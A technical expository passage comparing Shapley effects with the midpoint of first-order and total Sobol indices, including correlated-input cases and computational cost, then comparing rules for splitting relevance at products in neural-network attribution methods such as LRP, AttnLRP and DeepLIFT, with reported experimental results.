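*Sensitivity Analysis with Shapley Effects* (Plischke, 2022) compares the Shapley effect with the midpoint term by term. Both start from Sᵢ. For each set A of two or more inputs that includes i, the Shapley effect adds d(A)/|A| and the midpoint adds d(A)/2. Neither amount can be negative, and the first is never larger than the second, so the Shapley effect is at least Sᵢ and at most the midpoint. It equals the midpoint exactly when input i takes part in no interaction of three or more inputs.

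The five-term model shows both cases. If its inputs are independent with variance 1, each term also has variance 1, so the total variance is 5. The indices are the figures in the earlier table divided by 5. Input 1 has a first-order index of 0.2, a total index of 0.6, a midpoint of 0.4 and a Shapley effect of about 0.37. Without the triple product, its midpoint and Shapley effect would both be 0.375.

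The Ishigami function, a common test model with three inputs, contains only one interaction:

sin(X₁) + 7 sin²(X₂) + 0.1 X₃⁴ sin(X₁).

Its third input has no effect on average, so its first-order index is zero. But it changes how strongly the first input affects the output, and this interaction accounts for 24.4% of the variance. The third input's midpoint and Shapley effect are both 12.2%.

### How far the midpoint can be off

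The inequality also lets us calculate the midpoints' total error without computing any Shapley effects. The Shapley effects add up to 1 and none is larger than its midpoint, so the total error is the sum of the midpoints minus 1. No single midpoint can be off by more than this total.

In the five-term model the midpoints add up to 1.1, so each Shapley effect is at most 0.1 below its midpoint. Plischke and colleagues also study a model that multiplies eight inputs together, which creates interactions of every size. The formulas for its indices give the following figures:

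| Input | First-order index | Total index | Midpoint | Shapley effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2, each | 0.394 | 0.546 | 0.470 | 0.469 |
| 3 | 0.025 | 0.045 | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| 4 to 8, each | 0.004 | 0.007 | 0.006 | 0.006 |

The midpoints add up to about 1.003, so none can be off by more than 0.003. The model's factors all vary around 1, most of them only slightly, so the larger interactions have very little variance.

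If the factors vary around zero instead, the midpoint can be badly wrong. A product of ten independent inputs that each average zero gets all its variance from the ten-way interaction. As in the earlier ten-player game, the midpoints then add up to 5 instead of 1, so the analyst can at least see that they shouldn't be used.

This check requires accurate indices, but in practice analysts estimate them from a sample. Plischke and colleagues tested a 15-input model that has only pairwise interactions, so the midpoint and the Shapley effect should match for every input. With 2,048 sample points, the first input had an estimated first-order index of 0.003 and a total index of 0.057. Their midpoint is 0.030, but the estimated Shapley effect was 0.021. Another input's estimated first-order index was −0.004, although a ratio of variances cannot be negative. Small gaps between midpoints and Shapley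 effects, or a small excess over 1, can therefore be sampling noise.

### What correlation does to the bounds

When inputs are correlated, a dividend can be negative and the proof no longer applies. In the simplest failure, an input's total index falls below its first-order index. Iooss and Prieur (2017), in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*, consider a model whose output is just X₁, with a second input, X₂, that is correlated with X₁ but not used in the model. If both are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.8, X₁ has a first-order index of 1 but a total index of only 0.36, because much of X₁ can already be predicted from X₂. X₂ has a first-order index of 0.64 and a total index of 0.

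The Shapley effects, 0.68 and 0.32, are still the midpoints. The two bounds have only switched places, as they do for redundant players, and an analyst can correct this by switching them back.

With three inputs, swapping isn't always enough. Iooss and Prieur analyse the model

Y = X₁ + X₂X₃,

where all inputs are normal with an average of zero, and only X₁ and X₃ are correlated. If each input has a variance of 1 and the correlation is 0.7, the results are as follows:

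| | X₁ | X₂ | X₃ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order index | 0.500 | 0 | 0.245 | 0.745 |
| Total index | 0.255 | 0.500 | 0.255 | 1.010 |
| Midpoint | 0.378 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.878 |
| Shapley effect | 0.418 | 0.291 | 0.291 | 1 |

X₃'s Shapley effect is 29% of the variance, which is above both its first-order and total indices, even though those are almost equal at about 25%.

The dividends explain why. X₃ has a stand-alone value of 0.245. Its dividend with X₁ is −0.245, since the two inputs carry some of the same information, and its dividend with X₂ is 0.5, since the model multiplies them. The trio's dividend is also −0.245, because X₁ and X₂ can partly predict the product X₂X₃ without X₃, so adding X₃ to them brings less than the sum of its stand-alone value and pair dividends. These joint dividends nearly cancel in the total index. The Shapley effect counts half of each pair's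 dividend but only a third of the trio's loss, so it is higher than the midpoint, which counts half of every joint dividend. The signed bounds, which allow for dividends of either sign, would have given X₃ a range from −0.245 to 0.745.

The position of X₃'s Shapley effect depends on the strength of the correlation, whether positive or negative:

| Size of the correlation | Position of the Shapley effect of X₃ |
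|---|---|
| Below 0.655 | Above the first-order index and below the total index |
| 0.655 to 0.775 | Above both |
| Above 0.775 | Above the total index and below the first-order index |

In this model, the midpoint stops being an upper bound much sooner, at any nonzero correlation, because each input's midpoint is below its Shapley effect by the squared correlation divided by 12. The gap is less than 0.01 for correlations up to about 0.3, which is small enough to ignore in most applications. At a correlation of 0.7, it is 0.04 for each input.

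Physical models can also have strongly correlated inputs. Plischke and colleagues study a simulation of how fast a wildfire spreads, in which windy weather tends to come with dry fuel. When wind speed and the moisture of dead fuel had a rank correlation of −0.3, each input's total index was still larger than its first-order index. At −0.8, each input's total index was smaller than its first-order index, and the interaction between the two inputs was strongly negative.

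Some indices bound the Shapley effect even when the inputs are correlated. Lamboni (2026), in *Sharp inequalities between variance-based dependent sensitivity indices and Shapley effects*, replaces the correlated inputs with independent ones that carry the same information, does this in several orders, and averages the results. The Shapley effect always lies between the resulting main and total indices, which equal the Sobol indices when the inputs are independent. But Lamboni does not prove that the Shapley effect is also below the midpoint of the two indices.

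The new indices also take more computation than the Shapley effects. For ten inputs that all depend on each other, Lamboni's formula allows for up to 5,040 model runs per sample point, while Plischke and colleagues' method for computing the Shapley effects needs about 1,024.

Even a correct Shapley effect can be hard to interpret when inputs are correlated. Monteiro, Morio and colleagues (2026) note in *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* that it can't separate credit for an interaction from credit for a correlation. In the model above, X₂ and X₃ have the same Shapley effect of 0.291, but X₂'s first-order index would be zero at any correlation, while X₃'s first-order index is due entirely to X₁.

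### The cost of each measure

The midpoint's practical advantage is that it needs only 2d + 2 coalition worths for d features, counting the empty set, while exact Shapley values generally require all 2^d.

| Features | Worths for all midpoints | Worths for exact Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 8 |
| 10 | 22 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 42 | 1,048,576 |
| 30 | 62 | about 1.07 billion |

The difference is even larger when counted in predictions, since estimating one worth can take hundreds. Fumagalli and colleagues averaged over 512 substitute values for each set of features. With 20 features, that approach would take about 21,500 predictions for the midpoints and about 537 million for exact Shapley values.

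Herbinger and colleagues found a way to halve the computation for pure and full effects under the marginal method. Suppose we combine Alice's income with all of Bob's other features. We can use the model's prediction for this combination both for the case where we know only Alice's income and for the case where we know everything about Bob except his income. Each such prediction can therefore contribute to one person's pure effect and another's full effect.

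Exact Shapley values also take less computation than they used to. Earlier methods went through every order of arrival, which takes over 36 million calculations for ten inputs. Plischke and colleagues compute each set's worth only once and then derive the dividends, so they need 1,024 blocks of model runs. They consider up to 20 inputs feasible if the model takes almost no time to run.

Sampling weakens the midpoint's advantage much more. *A simple algorithm for global sensitivity analysis with Shapley effects* (Goda, 2020) estimates all the Shapley effects at once. The method starts with one random set of input values and replaces them one at a time, in random order, with values from a second set. Each replacement gives an estimate of what one input adds at that position in the order. Averaging over many repetitions gives estimates whose sum is correct on average. According to Lamboni, with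 independent inputs this takes about d + 1 model runs per repetition, the same as computing the total indices directly.

So an analyst who has enough computing time for the total indices can usually estimate Shapley effects too. More repetitions bring these estimates closer to the true values, but they don't correct a midpoint that includes half of a large three-way interaction. Fumagalli and colleagues add that, for some tree-based models, fast algorithms can compute Shapley values exactly under certain assumptions about the data.

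The midpoint has a clearer advantage when each worth is a single exact number and we can make very few predictions. If we replace absent features with fixed baseline values, 42 predictions give the exact midpoints for 20 features. The same number of predictions covers only two random orders of arrival, which would give very noisy Shapley values. Many published studies also report first-order and total indices, so we can calculate the midpoints from those even when the original model is no longer available.

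Engineers can often run an industrial simulation only a few times because, as Monteiro and colleagues note, one run can take days of computing time. They commonly fit a fast approximation to those runs and analyse that instead. Iooss and Prieur tried this on the Ishigami function with correlated inputs. Approximations built from 50, 100 and 200 runs explained 78%, 88% and 98% of the variation in the output. The 200-run approximation gave accurate Shapley effects after about 82,000 nearly instant evaluations, but accuracy dropped quickly with the weaker approximations. Errors in a poor approximation would also affect midpoints calculated from it, so with only 50 runs the quality of the approximation may matter more than the choice between the midpoint and the Shapley effect.

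## Multiplied signals in neural networks: half each, or all to one

Engineers can avoid many of these model runs when the model is a neural network, because they can see how it calculates its output. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Sebastian Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, needs one ordinary run and one backward pass. It divides the output among the units of the last layer, then divides each unit's part, called its relevance, among the units that feed into it, and so on down to the inputs.

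Most steps in a network are weighted sums. If a unit adds 6 and −2 to get 4, and its relevance is also 4, its inputs get 6 and −2. If its relevance is 8, they get 12 and −4. In general, input i receives from unit j

(zᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) × Rⱼ,

where zᵢ is the input's value, wᵢⱼ its weight, zⱼ the sum and Rⱼ the unit's relevance. In practice, a small number in the denominator prevents division by zero and absorbs a little relevance, and so do constant terms in the sum. Otherwise each layer's relevance adds up to the output, so the method is efficient.

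Multiplying two signals creates a joint surplus, whereas adding them does not. Many networks contain gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that multiply a signal to control how much of it passes through. If g is the gate, s the signal, and zero the baseline for both, then each is worth nothing alone and the pair is worth gs. The pair's dividend is therefore the whole product, and an attribution rule can give either factor any share of it, from none to all.

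### Four rules for a product

*Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (Arras, Arjona-Medina et al., 2019) compares four rules for dividing a product's relevance between a gate and a signal. In the table, R is the product's relevance, and the last column shows how each rule divides one unit of it between a gate of 0.5 and a signal of −0.6.

| Rule | Gate | Signal | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half each | R/2 | R/2 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
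| All to the signal | 0 | R | 0 and 1 |
| Proportional | R × g/(g + s) | R × s/(g + s) | −5 and 6 |
| Proportional by absolute value | R × abs(g)/(abs(g) + abs(s)) | R × abs(s)/(abs(g) + abs(s)) | 0.45 and 0.55 |

The symmetry argument for half shares is that they treat the two factors alike. Halving also corrects the double count in gradient times input, which credits each factor with the whole product gs. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) uses this connection to compute half shares quickly by halving the gradient at every product.

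The argument for giving the signal all the credit is that a gate controls the flow of information but is not information itself. Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues support this with deep Taylor decomposition, which looks for a nearby point where the relevance is zero and credits each factor for the change from there. In the networks they study, the gate comes from a sigmoid function, which is never zero, and the signal comes from a tanh function, which is zero at zero input. The nearest zero point therefore leaves the gate unchanged and sets the signal to zero, so the signal gets all the credit. The calculation is exact only if a straight line replaces the tanh curve near that point. For a signal input of 2, the tanh function gives 0.96, but the straight line gives 2.

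This argument changes the game as well as the rule. If a gate's baseline is its current value, the signal alone is worth gs and the gate adds nothing, so even the Shapley value gives everything to the signal. Another possible baseline is 0.5, the value of a sigmoid gate whose input is zero. With a gate of 0.9 and a signal of 2, the signal alone is then worth 1 and the pair is worth 1.8. Splitting the dividend of 0.8 equally gives the gate 0.4 and the signal 1.4. Much of the disagreement between "half" and "all" is therefore about which baseline represents an absent gate.

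The proportional rules give the larger factor more credit, which is hard to justify for a product. Suppose a gate and a signal are both 0.5, so each gets half. If we double the signal and halve the weight that follows the product, every prediction stays the same, but the gate's share falls to one third. The plain proportional rule also gives extreme shares when the factors have opposite signs, as the table shows. Using absolute values fixes only the extreme shares.

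### Tests on recurrent networks

The most direct comparison of the four rules, from 2019, used long short-term memory networks (LSTMs). An LSTM reads a sequence one item at a time, using gates to control what enters, stays in and leaves its memory. Transformers have since replaced LSTMs in most language applications, but these experiments have the advantage of changing only the product rule.

Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019) first tested explanation methods on simple arithmetic in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*. They trained 50 networks, each with a single memory cell, to add two marked numbers in a sequence and ignore the rest. They trained another 50 to subtract the second marked number from the first. A good explanation should assign scores that correlate closely with the two marked numbers and are zero for the others. For subtraction, the correlation with the second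 marked number should be −1.

| Rule | Addition: correlation with each number | Addition: relevance on the two numbers | Subtraction: correlation with each number | Subtraction: relevance on the two numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half each | 0.290 and 0.515 | 54% | 0.077 and −0.289 | 42% |
| All to the signal | 1.000 and 1.000 | 99.95% | 0.985 and −0.993 | 99% |
| Proportional | 0.008 and 0.101 | 18% | 0.031 and −0.084 | 15% |
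| Proportional by absolute value | 0.070 and 0.124 | 18% | 0.012 and −0.230 | 15% |

The second test used a network that rates film reviews. Arras and colleagues removed up to three words from each of 1,849 sentences and measured the change in accuracy. They scaled the results so that removing random words scored 0 and removing the words whose individual deletion mattered most scored 100. When they removed the most relevant words first from correctly classified sentences, the all-to-signal rule scored 97, the proportional rule 15, the absolute-value rule −1 and the half rule −3. They also removed the least relevant words first from misclassified sentences, where a good method should find the words that caused the error. The scores were then 49, 11, −1 and 3, in the same order.

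These results count against halving inside an LSTM, but not against equal shares for the inputs. The sum of two numbers has no joint surplus, so the Shapley value of the intended function gives each number its own value. The half rule went wrong because it divided credit at every gate and passed much of it to numbers that had no effect on the answer.

The arithmetic test also leaves out the case where the rules differ most in principle. Earlier versions of the task used separate marker inputs to show which numbers to add. Arras and colleagues omitted them because it is unclear how much credit a marker deserves. A marker acts on a number as a gate acts on a signal, so an experiment without separate markers can't show whether a controlling input should get half the credit or none.

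The all-to-signal rule's arithmetic results got worse when the networks had more memory cells. Arras and colleagues suspect this is because the gates then store some of the numbers. They also built a game in which coins count only if the agent collecting them has already picked up a moneybag. The reward comes at the end, and a modified LSTM learns to predict it from the agent's actions. In the sequences they show, the all-to-signal rule credited the coins but not the moneybag, while the half and proportional rules credited both. The network had stored the fact that the agent had the moneybag and used that information to open the gate for counting coins.

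Suppose the agent picks up the bag and then three coins, for a reward of 3. If we treat these events as players, each pair made up of the bag and one coin has a dividend of 1, so the Shapley value gives 1½ to the bag and ½ to each coin. Giving all the credit to the coins would be a serious mistake for someone trying to teach the agent to pick up the bag. This experiment has no accuracy score, but it clearly shows that the gate can carry information that matters.

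### Attention in language models

Transformers multiply the value vector of each token (a word or part of a word) by an attention weight. To compute the weights for a given token, the model compares that token's query vector with the key vectors of other tokens. A softmax function turns the resulting match scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The model then adds up the weighted value vectors.

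In 2022, Ameen Ali and colleagues extended LRP to transformers by treating the attention weights as constants, which gives all the credit to the values. AttnLRP, which Reduan Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses what they call the uniform rule:

relevance of the weight = relevance of the value = ½ × relevance of their product.

The attention weight's half goes back through the softmax to the match score, where the rule splits it equally between the query and the key. AttnLRP's rule is also based on deep Taylor decomposition, so that framework alone doesn't determine whether each factor gets half or one gets everything.

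Arras and colleagues compared the two methods in 2025 on about 29,000 sentences in which a model had to choose between a singular and a plural verb. They treated the verb's subject as the correct explanation. The table shows how often one of the two most relevant tokens belonged to the subject, and what fraction of the positive relevance fell on the subject.

| Model | Top two tokens: all to the value | Top two tokens: AttnLRP | Relevance on subject: all to the value | Relevance on subject: AttnLRP |
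|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base | 0.688 | 0.775 | 0.208 | 0.260 |
| BERT large | 0.560 | 0.641 | 0.187 | 0.224 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.738 | 0.705 | 0.367 | 0.318 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.823 | 0.779 | 0.407 | 0.351 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.690 | 0.884 | 0.221 | 0.387 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.747 | 0.885 | 0.241 | 0.364 |

AttnLRP did better on the BERT and Llama models, and the all-to-value rule did better on GPT-2. Arras and colleagues could not explain the difference. One difficulty is that AttnLRP also needs a rule for the softmax, which the other method skips, and that rule doesn't preserve the total. For example, if all match scores are equal, the amounts it passes back to them sum to zero.

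One token can also supply both factors of a product. A verb's subject, for example, provides both a value and the key that helps determine its attention weight, so some of the credit given to the weight goes back to the subject. In the extreme case of x × x, x gets all the credit however we split the product. Scores for whole tokens are therefore only indirect evidence about the split.

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports different results for BERT classifiers of film reviews. It compares both methods with the effect of removing each token individually. On short reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, the correlation was 0.52 for the all-to-value rule and 0.22 for AttnLRP. On longer reviews from IMDB, the correlations were 0.26 and 0.25, respectively.

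You et al. attribute much of the gap to the softmax rule. When the match scores are all zero, the softmax still gives every token the same positive weight, and this default weight can be counted as evidence under the rule. When the scores are large but similar, the rule's straight-line estimate can miss the effect of removing a token. Replacing AttnLRP's treatment of attention with the all-to-value rule helped most in the middle and later layers. But each replacement also removed the half split, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the softmax rule from that of the half split.

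A small example suggests that You and colleagues are probably right to suspect the softmax of causing AttnLRP's low score. If the output is gs + t, with gs = 4 and t = 1, removing g, s or t lowers it by 4, 4 or 1 respectively. Splitting the product equally gives g, s and t shares of 2, 2 and 1, which correlate perfectly with those losses. Giving the whole product to the signal, s, makes the shares 0, 4 and 1, and the correlation falls to 0.28. Halving therefore does better by this measure for a single product, so the low score must come from something else, such as the softmax or repeated halving.

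*Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) reports that when Achtibat and colleagues tested AttnLRP on question answering, the token it ranked most relevant was part of the correct answer 94% of the time. With their own implementation of LRP, Lee and Millan Arias got 95.1% on Flan-T5 using AttnLRP's rules, and 93.7% on RoBERTa without them. A method can therefore score highly without AttnLRP's rules, but these figures can't show which rules are better because the models were different.

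### Two times three times four

A more basic problem with halving is that, when there are three factors, their shares depend on the order of multiplication. You et al. use the example 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If the network multiplies 2 by 3 first, halving gives 12 to the 4 and 12 to the product of 2 and 3, which is then split into 6 for each. If it multiplies 3 by 4 first, the 2 gets 12 and the 3 and 4 get 6 each.

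| Method | Share of 2 | Share of 3 | Share of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half each, computed as (2 × 3) × 4 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Half each, computed as 2 × (3 × 4) | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Proportional, computed as (2 × 3) × 4 | 5.76 | 8.64 | 9.60 |
| Proportional, computed as 2 × (3 × 4) | 3.43 | 8.82 | 11.76 |
| Shapley value with a zero baseline | 8 | 8 | 8 |

With a zero baseline, the three factors have a single dividend of 24, because the product is zero if any of them is missing. The Shapley value divides it into equal thirds. Each halving step correctly splits the credit between two multiplied quantities, but one of those quantities stands for two inputs. The same thing happened when two programmers formed a studio and negotiated with a designer as one party. Averaging the shares from halving over all three possible groupings would give equal thirds.

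The distortion grows with the number of factors. If a network multiplies ten inputs one after another, the last gets half the credit and the first two get 1/512 each.

You et al. also found the problem in trained networks. They built two models that classify small images of handwritten digits and compute the same function, but multiply the query, key and value matrices in a different order. AttnLRP's explanations of the two models correlated at only 0.79. Ordinary transformers have a softmax between the two multiplications, so they can't be regrouped this way, but the half rule still gives more credit to factors that are multiplied in later.

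Could a different rule for pairs solve this? Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Hyperbolic Neural Networks via Geometry-Aware Relevance Propagation*, prove that only one can, if all factors are greater than 1 and the rule is continuous, treats both factors alike and uses only their values. It divides credit in proportion to logarithms:

share of a = R × log a / (log a + log b).

The reason is easiest to see with powers of 2. 8 × 4 is five 2s multiplied together, and each 2 should get one fifth of the product. The 8 contains three of them, so it should get three fifths, which is log 8 / (log 8 + log 4). For 2 × 3 × 4, the logarithmic shares are about 5.23, 8.30 and 10.47, whichever multiplication comes first.

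These are not equal thirds, because the rule uses only the number 6, which could be one input or the product of two. To get equal thirds step by step, the rule would also need the number of inputs in each factor. The logarithmic rule is of little use in neural networks because it fails for zero and negative numbers, and gates are never greater than 1.

### Hyperbolic networks

Xiong and colleagues found more serious failures of halving in hyperbolic neural networks. These networks represent data as points in a curved space where the available room grows exponentially with distance from the centre, which suits data with a tree-like structure. To move between curved and flat coordinates, the networks multiply a whole vector x by a scale factor that depends on the length of x.

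The half rule gives half the relevance to the vector and half to the scale factor. Since the scale factor depends on the vector's length, Xiong and colleagues pass its half back to the coordinates in proportion to their squares. Coordinate i therefore receives

½Rᵢ + ½ × (xᵢ² / sum of all squared coordinates) × total relevance,

where Rᵢ is the relevance of the same coordinate after scaling.

Suppose a vector has two equal coordinates and only the first has any relevance after scaling. The half rule gives them shares of ¾ and ¼. Doing the same conversion in two steps, through a second coordinate system, produces the same output, but the half rule then gives ⅝ and ⅜. With more steps, the shares approach one half each, although the function never changes.

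Xiong and colleagues also tested the vector (0.2, 0.3, −0.1), where the output is the first coordinate after scaling. The table compares their results with the exact bounds and Shapley values, which follow from the formula for the scale factor with a baseline of zero for each coordinate.

| | First coordinate | Second coordinate | Third coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half each, one step | 0.1351 | 0.0676 | 0.0075 |
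| Half each, two steps | 0.0976 | 0.1013 | 0.0113 |
| All to the signal, one or two steps | 0.2102 | 0 | 0 |
| Stand-alone value | 0.2027 | 0 | 0 |
| Last-in contribution | 0.2102 | 0.0068 | 0.0008 |
| Shapley value | 0.2065 | 0.0034 | 0.0004 |

No dividend is negative here, so the stand-alone values and last-in contributions are the true pessimistic and optimistic bounds. The half rule gives the second coordinate about ten times its optimistic bound in one step and fifteen times in two steps. Halving each product inside a network can therefore lead to shares that no division of the inputs' dividends could produce. The all-to-signal rule stays within the bounds and gives the first coordinate its maximum.

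The cause is again the baseline. Halving treats the scale factor as if it could be zero, but it is about 1.05 here and would be 1 if all the coordinates were zero. Measured from a baseline of 1, it adds only 0.0102 to the first coordinate's 0.2. Xiong and colleagues make a similar point by letting the curvature of the space go to zero. The scale factor then goes to 1 and the second coordinate stops affecting the output, but the half rule still gives it the same fraction of the credit.

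They also consider rules that give the vector any fixed fraction of the relevance. Only fractions of 0 and 1 give the same result however many steps the conversion takes, and only 1 also gives the right answer in flat space. This is a strong argument for the all-to-signal rule when the multiplier is a scale factor that carries almost no information of its own. It doesn't apply to the gate in the moneybag game, whose only purpose was to carry information about an earlier event.

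### Averaging the first-in and last-in effects

Networks can create a joint surplus without multiplying signals. Many units output the sum of their inputs if it is positive and zero otherwise, so one input can determine how much another affects the output. Standard LRP passes relevance through this function unchanged, which can hide the surplus.

DeepLIFT, which Avanti Shrikumar, Peyton Greenside and Anshul Kundaje introduced in 2017, includes a rule for this case called RevealCancel. DeepLIFT compares a network's activity with its activity on a reference input. RevealCancel separates the change in a unit's input into a positive part p and a negative part n. If f is the unit's function and x₀ its reference input, then

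credit for p = ½[f(x₀ + p) − f(x₀)] + ½[f(x₀ + p + n) − f(x₀ + n)],

and likewise for n. The first bracket is the effect of p when it arrives first, and the second is its effect when it arrives last. The credit is therefore the midpoint, which with only two parties is also the Shapley value.

For example, a network can compute the smaller of two positive numbers a and b as a − max(0, a − b). With a = 3, b = 1 and a reference of zero, the inner unit receives 3 and −1 and outputs 2. The input 3 adds 3 to the output if it arrives first and 2 if it arrives last, for an average of 2½. The input −1 adds 0 if it arrives first and −1 if it arrives last, for an average of −½. The network subtracts this unit's output from a, so a gets 3 − 2½ = ½ and b gets ½.

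This is the right answer for equal shares, because the smaller of the two numbers is zero if either is missing. Standard LRP divides the inner unit's output into 3 and −1, which leaves a with 3 − 3 = 0 and b with 1. It therefore gives b the whole surplus, although nobody has classified either number as a gate or a signal.

RevealCancel has the same grouping problem as the half rule when a unit has more than two inputs, because it treats all positive inputs as one group and all negative inputs as another. For inputs of 1, 1 and −1, it assigns 0.75, 0.75 and −0.5, whereas the Shapley values are about 0.83, 0.83 and −0.67.

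The same average, applied to a product with a zero reference, would give each factor half. But Arras and colleagues note that DeepLIFT was not designed for products. Other researchers combined a simpler DeepLIFT rule with the all-to-signal rule in recurrent networks and found that the combination performed about as well as LRP.

### What faithfulness tests can decide

Most of these studies rely on faithfulness tests, which remove the inputs that a method ranks highest and measure how much the output changes. These tests can't determine how to split a single product. If the output is gs, removing either factor reduces it to zero, so shares of 100 and 0, 50 and 50, or 0 and 100 all get the same score.

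The tests also depend only on how the shares rank the inputs. Correlations with the effect of removing each input use the amounts too, but they don't change if we double all the shares, so we can't use them to check whether the shares add up to the total. They also measure closeness to the last-in contribution, which is one of the disputed rules.

Different tests can favour different rules. You and colleagues also compared removing the least relevant tokens first with removing the most relevant first. On the short reviews, AttnLRP scored 0.83 and the all-to-value rule 0.79, reversing their order by correlation. Ranking tokens by the effect of removing each individually scored 0.78. On the IMDB reviews, the all-to-value rule did better, with 6.75 to AttnLRP's 6.36, and ranking by individual removal scored 3.14.

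Xiong and colleagues used two tests on hyperbolic networks. The first removes the highest-ranked inputs, and a larger drop in the model's confidence is better. The second keeps only those inputs, and a smaller drop is better.

| Data and test | All to the signal | Half each | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, remove | 0.670 | 0.562 | 0.193 |
| Handwritten digits, keep | −0.003 | 0.063 | 0.193 |
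| Brain recordings, remove | 0.313 | 0.310 | 0.057 |
| Brain recordings, keep | −0.111 | −0.106 | 0.058 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, remove | 0.637 | 0.588 | 0.664 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, keep | 0.277 | 0.505 | 0.663 |

The all-to-signal rule beats halving in every row, though barely on the brain recordings. But on photographs, removing pixels in random order does more damage than removing them in the order either rule gives. Scattered missing pixels probably make a photograph look unlike anything the model saw in training, so part of the drop is unrelated to which pixels matter.

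Faithfulness tests are better at finding large errors, such as relevance assigned to inputs that have no effect. The arithmetic tests exposed this kind of error in the half rule. Comparing two networks that compute the same function is even more informative, because it needs no assumption about the correct shares. If the explanations differ, at least one reflects how someone wrote the calculation rather than what the network computes.

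A cleaner experiment would change only the product rule, keep the softmax rule fixed, and compare the shares with exact Shapley values on short sentences. It would show which product rule comes closest to dividing the tokens' joint surplus equally, but not whether a token that only directs attention deserves an equal share.
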